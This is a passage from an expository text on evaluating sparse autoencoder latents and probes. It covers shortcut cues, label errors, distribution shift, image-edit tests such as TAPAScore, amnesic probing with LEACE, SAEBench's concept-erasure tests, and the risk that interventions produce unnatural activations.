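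### Endings, numbers and length in text

Shortcuts are harder to notice in text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes could distinguish text written by people from text written by ChatGPT-3.5. One latent had an AUC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It separated the classes because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The probes read only the last token of each text, so this incidental formatting difference directly affected their input.

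Comparing the SAE with the original activations would not have revealed the shortcut, because a probe on either can use it. When the researchers ran their ordinary logistic-regression probe on more than 2.5 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation. Two probes can therefore agree closely even when neither detects the labelled concept.

Another task was to decide whether a headline appeared during Barack Obama's presidency. A latent for strings of numbers reached an AUC of 0.78, and a latent for dates and percentages reached 0.81 on the equivalent task for Donald Trump. Kantamneni and colleagues classify both latents as potentially spurious. A number such as "2012" is a legitimate clue to a headline's date, so whether using it counts as a shortcut depends on the claim being tested. Accuracy based on such numbers would support a claim that the code helps to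 date headlines, but not a claim that a latent represents the Obama presidency.

A single latent had AUCs of 0.990, 0.988 and 0.991 on three tasks about different news topics. If all three tasks used the same articles, with one topic each, these scores would be impossible, because a latent's values put the articles in a single order and at most two topics can be at the ends of it. The positives and negatives must therefore differ in some way that comes from how the tasks were constructed. The researchers attribute the scores to text length, and the same latent had an AUC of 1.000 on a task whose label is whether a text is short.

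Reading a description of this latent would not have revealed the shortcut, because a language model had described the latent as responding to mathematical or programming notation. The model had described the punctuation latent as responding to statistics and measurements. To find a shortcut, a researcher needs to look at the examples and at simple properties such as their length and last character.

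### When a good latent loses points

Labels can also be wrong. CoLA is a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent with an AUC of 0.76 that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text. Many of its apparent false alarms were on sentences that really were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go", which the dataset labels as grammatical. The researchers then asked three large language models to judge 1,000 random sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for 25% of them.

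The panel of language models isn't a perfect standard either. In an earlier check, reported in the paper that introduced CoLA, the majority view of native speakers differed from the labels on only 13% of sentences. If both checks used similar sentences, the panel must have disagreed with the native speakers' majority view on at least 12% of them.

Suppose a share q of the labels is wrong, and a classifier with true accuracy t makes mistakes that are unrelated to the labelling errors. The accuracy measured against the labels is

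measured accuracy = t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q = q + t(1 − 2q)

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect latent scores 0.75 and a latent with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.70, so the real difference of 10 points shrinks to 5.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern are worse, because a probe can learn them. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong. A perfect latent has a measured accuracy of only 0.75, because it disagrees with every wrong label. A probe that reproduces half of the labelling errors and makes no other mistakes scores 0.875.

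Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original CoLA labels, one using the single latent, one using 128 latents and one using the activation. All three agreed with the panel's labels about equally often. On the sentences where the panel disputed the original label, the single latent did best and the activation probe did considerably worse than the other two. This fits the idea that a classifier with only one latent has little capacity to learn labelling errors. But since the single latent was no more accurate overall, it must have done worse on the undisputed sentences. The result is therefore better evidence that the single latent is less affected by bad labels than that it identifies grammatical sentences better.

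### Inputs from outside the training data

Distribution shift, a difference between the training and test examples, can reveal that a latent is narrower than its label. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues used probes to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The best latent, described as responding to living rooms and parlours, had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations. The researchers had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one.

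Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the label was supposed to mean. The latent detects the English phrase almost perfectly. Translating the test set changed the class from texts that contain certain words to texts that mention a certain kind of room, and the latent doesn't detect the second class in French. Some of the other shifted tests, which replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, raise the same issue.

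The English examples may also have contained a shortcut. A latent described as responding to technical terms in computing and engineering had an AUC of 0.92 on the English task and 0.45 on the French one. Perhaps the English texts without the phrase were more technical on average than those with it, although the latent's description could be wrong.

### New combinations of known concepts

A test can also fail to represent new inputs that combine familiar concepts in new ways. If every rose in the training images has green leaves around it, a probe can learn to rely partly on the leaves, and will then do worse on roses in a vase. The ability to handle such combinations is called compositional generalisation.

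Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested it on artificial activations, where they controlled which concepts occurred together. The design was as follows:

1. Each example contains a fixed number of active concepts, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. The activation is a random linear mixture of them with fewer coordinates than there are concepts.
2. The label is "yes" if concept 1 has a strength above 0.5.
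3. In the training data, whenever concept 1 is active, all its companions come from the first half of the list of concepts.
4. In the test data, concept 1 is always active and its companions come from the second half.

Every concept occurs in training, but a probe that detects concept 1 from the concepts that usually occur with it will fail on the test. Concept 1's value exceeds 0.5 in half of the test examples, so chance accuracy is 0.5.

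One test used 100 concepts, 10 of them active at once, and 47 activation coordinates. A linear probe on the activation reached 0.68 accuracy on the new combinations with at least 1,000 training examples. Every kind of SAE did worse than the probe, while sparse coding with learned atoms reached 0.88. When the researchers supplied the true atoms, sparse coding scored about 0.97 in tests with 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the labels were recoverable across that range.

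More training data did not close the gap for SAEs. Sparse coding with learned atoms beat the linear probe by 0.92 to 0.83 with up to 500 concepts, but fell behind it with many more, as learning the atoms became harder.

"Yes" is less common in the training data than in the test data because some training examples lack concept 1. A probe's threshold may therefore suit the training data better, which would lower its test accuracy. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, yet with 1,000 concepts, the AUC of the SAEs' best single latents on new combinations still fell towards 0.5 as more concepts were active at once, so poor thresholds can't explain the whole failure.

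These results come from artificial data with random directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language, and their own tests on language models used ordinary held-out text. So we don't yet know how much worse a trained language model's SAE performs on new combinations.

### Collages and natural photographs

The published benchmark doesn't control which classes appear together, though collages make this easy. If its flower set has 10 kinds, as its scores suggest, there are only 210 ways to choose four of them, so with 2,000 random training collages, nearly every choice in the test set has already appeared in training. A set of 17 animals allows 2,380 choices, and about 57% of the test collages would repeat a choice from training. A simple change would be to keep all collages that contain both a rose and a tulip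 out of training and test on them.

Another advantage of collages is their complete labels. In a natural photograph, an apparent false alarm may be a real flower that the labeller overlooked. However, Klotz and colleagues object that the collages lack visual richness, which may limit their use for evaluating larger SAEs. A dictionary with thousands of latents may represent shadows, poses and the relations between objects, and few of these latents would activate on a collage of separate objects.

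Objects in natural photographs also vary much more in size than those in collages, which makes pooling important. An image network such as DINOv2 computes an activation for each patch of an image, and Fel and colleagues pooled these into one vector per collage before training their SAEs. Each object in a collage covers about a quarter of the image, but a flower in a photograph might cover only 4 of 196 patches.

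Suppose the encoder's weighted sum for a flower latent is 2 on these four patches and 0 on the others, and its offset is −0.5. Averaging the activations before encoding gives 8/196 − 0.5, which is negative, so the latent does not activate. Encoding each patch first gives 1.5 on the four flower patches, and taking the maximum across patches keeps that value. A low score after averaging may therefore be due to the small size of the flowers rather than a fault in the atoms.

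Taking the maximum causes a different problem, because a false alarm on any one patch counts for the whole image. If a latent has false alarms on 1% of patches, and these are independent, it will have at least one in 86% of images. Neighbouring patches resemble one another, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be high enough to make a fairly good latent look poor. Labels for individual patches avoid both problems but take more work to produce.

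Natural photographs also contain objects that tend to occur together. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of rooms, 200 show a dining table, and forks appear in 160 of these and in 8 of the others. A latent for dining tables correctly predicts whether a fork is present in 95% of the photographs, compared with a floor of 83%. Scoring it only on the 200 photographs with dining tables shows that it can't distinguish tables with forks from tables without, because it always predicts a fork and is right 80% of the time, which is no better than the floor for that group.

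Klotz and colleagues warn that such co-occurrence can produce a good match with a label, and they use edited image pairs to change one attribute at a time. They also note that an SAE may merge concepts that usually occur together into one latent. If forks and knives share a latent, we can't detect this using a test set in which they always appear together.

### Building a class set

A researcher can prevent many of these problems before fitting any probes:

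1. Include several levels of detail. A set might have four broad categories, several kinds within each, and pairs that look alike, such as rubies and garnets. Scores for the different levels should stay separate, because a high score on the broad categories can hide a failure on the kinds.

2. Match the nuisance properties, meaning those that should not affect the label. For images these include background, object size and, where possible, colour. For text they include length, source and final characters. As a check, fit a classifier that sees only these properties. If it beats the floor on held-out examples, the classes still differ in something other than the concept. A classifier given only length and the last character would probably have exposed both the news-topic and the punctuation shortcuts.

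3. Add negatives from outside the label list, drawn from the kinds of input the network normally receives. People should check a sample of them for unlabelled positives.

4. Take some test examples from a source that contributed nothing to training, such as a different photo collection or group of writers, and withhold some combinations of familiar concepts. An ordinary test set is still necessary for measuring how much the score falls.

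5. Audit a random sample of labels, with at least two people judging each example without seeing the probe's answer. Rechecking only the examples on which a latent disagrees with the label is unfair to its competitors, because every correction then raises that latent's score.

6. Report a score for each class, and for important combinations such as flowers on plain backgrounds. Nine classes at 0.99 and one at 0.59 average 0.95, which would look like uniformly good performance. Each group also needs enough examples. With 50 positives and a recall of 0.90, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, and with 400 it is 1.5.

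## From decoding a class to showing that a latent tracks it

Carefully chosen classes remove many shortcut cues, but only the ones the researcher thought of. A high score still shows only that a latent correlates with a label in the chosen examples. Klotz and colleagues matched the latents of a TopK SAE to objects in photographs of everyday scenes, and the four images that most strongly activated the latent for "sports ball" were all tennis scenes. One of them had neither the label nor a visible ball. The latent probably represents tennis, and it predicts the label because tennis scenes often contain a ball.

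Researchers test what a latent tracks by changing one thing in the input and measuring the latent. This doesn't show whether the network uses the latent, because even a latent that represents balls may have no effect on later computation. To test that, researchers change the latent and measure the output, but this second test can't replace the first. Suppose a latent tracks tennis. Erasing the ball from a tennis photograph would leave the latent active, showing that it doesn't track balls. Setting it to zero might well change the network's answer to "is there a ball?", so a researcher who ran only the second test could still mistake it for a ball latent.

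### Changing one thing in the picture

Klotz and colleagues built two sets of image pairs for the first kind of experiment. In synCUB, an image-editing model gives a photographed bird an attribute shown in a second picture, such as a spotted breast, and is supposed to leave the rest of the photograph unchanged. The set has 2,933 pairs and covers 43 attributes. In synCOCO, which has 2,534 pairs, the same model erases every instance of one kind of object, such as umbrellas, from an everyday scene. The model only removes objects in this set because adding them often produces implausible scenes.

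Binary matching pursuit first assigns each attribute a coalition of latents, using the original photographs. A coalition counts as 1 if any of its latents is on, and as 0 otherwise. The perturbation score, called TAPAScore, is

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change, from before the edit to after it, in the coalition for the added attribute, and Δ_rem is the same average for the removed attribute. Perfect coalitions give Δ_add = 1 and Δ_rem = −1, so the maximum score is 2. On synCOCO, where edits add nothing, Δ_add is set to 0 and the maximum is 1.

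Suppose ten edits change a solid breast to a spotted one, with these invented results:

| Coalition | Switches on | Switches off | No change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spotted breast" (added) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| "Solid breast" (removed) | 0 | 4 | 6 | −0.4 |

The score is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. If the coalitions had responded to the bird's shape or the background, the edits would have changed nothing and the score would be 0.

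The score doesn't measure how strongly a latent responds. A latent whose activation falls from 3 to 0.1 counts as unchanged, and so does a coalition in which two of three latents switch off. The score can therefore be low even when there is a real but partial response.

### Better matches, weaker responses

On CLIP activations for birds, TopK dictionaries matched the labels better as they grew, up to 2,048 latents, but their perturbation score peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Choosing a dictionary by its matching score would have meant picking one whose latents respond poorly to the attributes they supposedly represent. One possible reason is that latents in a large dictionary become specific to a species. A latent for cardinals predicts "red breast" well, but it may stay active when an editor repaints only the breast.

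Other SAE designs behaved differently. On birds, the perturbation score closely followed the matching score for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and it stayed roughly level for JumpReLU SAEs when coalitions could include several latents. On everyday scenes, the perturbation score eventually fell as dictionaries grew for every design except Matryoshka, which scored lower overall. The declines were milder on DINOv2 activations, so they depend partly on the network.

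Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores across SAE designs and dictionary sizes. On synCUB, the correlation was positive for every matching method. On synCOCO, it was near zero for coalitions and negative for single best latents. Each correlation uses only 24 points (four designs at six sizes), but the synCOCO result is enough to show that a good match with labels can't replace a test with edited images.

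A latent might also respond to any edit, regardless of what changed. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often coalitions switched on or off when their own attribute had not changed. This happened in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but 21% is not negligible. Some of the switching may come from shared latents. For example, a single "yellow" latent could belong to the coalitions for both yellow heads and yellow throats. If edited images generally activated fewer latents, Δ_add and Δ_rem would both fall on synCUB, and the effect would largely cancel out. On synCOCO nothing cancels the effect, so it would look like successful removal.

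### Limits of the editor and the labels

The image editor often fails. A person checked every synCOCO pair, including the 2,504 that had passed an automatic check, and rejected 36% of those, mostly because part of the object was still there. All the edited pairs for computer mice failed. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged. When annotators later checked a random sample of unflagged pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so the final set probably still contains some bad edits. Such edits would lower the score of a latent that correctly stays on because, for example, half an umbrella is still visible.

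Errors in the labels also matter, because the labels determine which latents the test measures. In one SAE, the coalition for "purple underparts" was most active on four birds without them. Few birds in the dataset have this attribute, and Klotz and colleagues think the SAE saw too few examples to learn it. If the labels lead to the wrong coalition, the perturbation score will be low even when a better latent exists elsewhere in the dictionary.

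### Decodable but not needed

Edited images show what a latent responds to, but not whether the network's output depends on it. Language researchers met this problem before SAEs were in use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which a linguistic property is held constant. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They compared these networks with others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

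For one type of network, a probe detected tense with 82.8% accuracy after the past-tense training and 82.9% after the ordinary training, against a floor of 50%. Results were similar for detecting whether subjects and objects were singular or plural. Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 61–64%, but it still hardly depended on whether tense varied in the training data. The software that sorted sentences by tense matched the benchmark's own labels only 89% of the time, so the past-tense training data probably included a few present-tense verbs.

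An artificial task avoids that weakness. A network had to classify whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter, and Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could still identify which strings contained a c with accuracy well above chance, so networks with spare capacity evidently keep information they don't need. The probe was less accurate when the network's activations had fewer coordinates.

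### Erasing a property from the activation

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by erasing a property and measuring the damage. They applied the method to BERT's predictions of words:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activation.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads. For a single direction w of length 1, this replaces x with x − (w·x)w.
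3. Repeat with new classifiers until none does more than one percentage point better than the floor.
4. Pass the resulting activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and record its accuracy.

A fall in accuracy might come from damaging the activation in general, so they also removed equally many random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. (It could see the words it was predicting.)

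| Property | Floor | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

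A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet erasing this information does not make word prediction worse. Across the properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed word prediction, though six properties are too few for a firm conclusion.

The result for phrases applies only to this layer and task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT and it had to guess them from context, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. The effect was larger in middle layers. Their method erases only what a linear classifier can read, and later layers sometimes recovered the property.

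Removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions is not a precise intervention. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final layer. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal must have destroyed other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property. Each cell below gives word accuracy after erasing the property, followed by accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

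| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech (45 classes) | Part of speech (12 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

In two of the three cases, the original method did less damage than random removal, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses the property. The newer methods pass this control every time, but the effect appears much smaller with them. Erasing grammatical relations causes a drop of 7 to 15 percentage points, compared with 87 under the original method.

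### Zeroing latents and watching probes

A researcher can erase a concept by setting its SAE latents to zero. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced two tests based on this to measure how cleanly an SAE separates concepts, and SAEBench later adopted both.

Both tests need a way to find the latents for a concept. They train a linear probe with weights p on the original activations and give latent i, whose atom is dᵢ, the attribution score

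Iᵢ = (p·dᵢ) × (average of zᵢ on positives − average of zᵢ on negatives)

A latent's score is how much it adds to the gap between positives and negatives in the probe's weighted sum. The score is zero if the latent is equally active on both groups or if its atom is at right angles to the probe's weights.

Targeted probe perturbation measures whether different classes have different latents:

1. Take several related classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and train a probe for each.
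2. For each class, find the k latents with the highest attribution scores. The main results use k = 20.
3. Set the latents of one class to zero and measure the accuracy of every probe.
4. Repeat for each class. The score is the average fall in accuracy for the class whose latents are zero, minus the average fall for the other classes.

If zeroing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe from 0.95 to 0.65 and the other probes from 0.95 to 0.93, dentists contribute 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would make good separation negative, but the text treats high scores as good.)

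Spurious-correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned a shortcut cue:

1. Train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The probe learns gender as well as profession.
2. Train a second probe for gender and find the k latents with the largest attribution scores for it, positive or negative.
3. Set these latents to zero and test the first probe on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.
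4. Compare the gain in accuracy with the largest gain one could expect:

score = (A_zeroed − A_biased) / (A_direct − A_biased)

A_biased is the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set before zeroing the gender latents, A_zeroed is its accuracy after zeroing them, and A_direct is the accuracy of a probe trained to predict profession without the bias. With invented accuracies of 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95, the score is (0.82 − 0.70)/(0.95 − 0.70) = 0.48. If the gender latents also carried information about profession, zeroing them could lower accuracy and make the score negative.

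In the method that inspired this test, a person chose the irrelevant latents. The 2024 paper tried a language model as the judge instead, but scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81, so SAEBench selects latents by attribution alone.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on both tests at the usual sparsity levels, and ReLU SAEs did worst. As dictionaries grew, spurious-correlation removal got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka SAEs. The decline persisted in most designs when the researchers varied k, the number of zeroed latents, from 5 to 500, which suggests that it doesn't occur only because a fixed k is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts too finely. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage in spurious-correlation removal on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, perhaps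 because it represents professions and gender less clearly.

On targeted probe perturbation, SAEs for an untrained copy of Pythia-1B scored higher than SAEs for the trained model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the scores are not comparable across models, because probes on the untrained model start from lower accuracy. Still, a high score alone does not show that an SAE has isolated concepts the model learned.

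### Deleting the latents a probe relies on

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* applies a simpler test to images. For each of 100 classes, it zeroes the N latents with the largest weights in a full-code probe, with N from 1 to 32, and records how far accuracy on that class falls. With CLIP and BLIP2, SAEs that allow only about 10 active latents per image tended to lose the most accuracy when N was small, even at N = 1.

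The paper compares these losses with the coherence of a latent's images, measured by how many other active latents the images share. Across 18 SAEs per network, the correlation at N = 1 was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. At N = 32 it fell to 0.16 for CLIP and was no longer statistically significant. Coherent latents thus seem to make deletion more effective, but sparsity may explain part of this. When few latents are active, each has to carry more of the information about the class, and the sparsest SAEs also tended to have more coherent latents.

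The test will almost inevitably reduce accuracy, because it removes the inputs that the probe weights most heavily. It also measures accuracy only on the target class, so a latent shared by all dogs could look like a good latent for one breed. Targeted probe perturbation would reveal this, because the probes for other breeds would lose accuracy too.

These SAE tests all measure the accuracy of a probe that the researcher added, so none of them shows that the network uses a latent. The two SAEBench tests don't run the rest of the model. RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, examines the model's own output. It copies selected latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris" and has the model complete sentences about Paris. If the SAE separates the attributes well, the completions will place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The neutrino experiment described earlier also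 measured the network's own output.

### When the intervention does the damage

One objection to tests that alter activations is that the network might never produce the altered activation itself, so its response may reveal little about normal operation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple proof that this can happen. Suppose the activations of a class fill a disc of radius r, with two of them on its edge at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to the centre. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also measured this divergence in real networks, where SAE reconstructions differed from natural activations even before anyone changed a latent.

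Whether a change to an activation matters depends on the claim being tested. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't affect the product. A harmful change activates a pathway that natural inputs don't. That pathway may produce the answer the researcher predicted, so a successful intervention doesn't prove the proposed mechanism.

SAEBench's two probe tests reduce the problem by adding the reconstruction error back after zeroing the latents. If L is the set of zeroed latents, the altered activation is

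x′ = x − Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in L

Everything the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in place. Zero is an ordinary value for a sparse latent, so zeroing one is a milder intervention than multiplying it by 15, as some experiments do. The remaining latents may still form an unnatural combination, such as petals and a stem without a flower. For methods that learn which directions to alter, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without making the intervention less accurate. They present it as a first step, and it does not directly apply to zeroing the latents of an SAE that has already been trained.

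Removing random directions is a useful but imperfect control. A direction that separates classes usually carries more of the activation's variation than a random one, so removing the same number of random directions usually changes the activation less.

An intervention can also alter a neighbouring concept. In the earlier example, flowers add the direction (1, 0), greenery adds (0.6, 0.8), and the best flower probe has weights (0.8, −0.6). Erasing the probe's direction leaves the greenery direction unchanged but turns the flower direction into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the greenery direction. No linear probe can then distinguish a flower from a little extra greenery, and the network may respond to every flower as if it were greenery. Zeroing an SAE latent with the atom (1, 0) would remove the flower and keep the greenery intact if the SAE has learned the right atoms and the latent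 has the right value.
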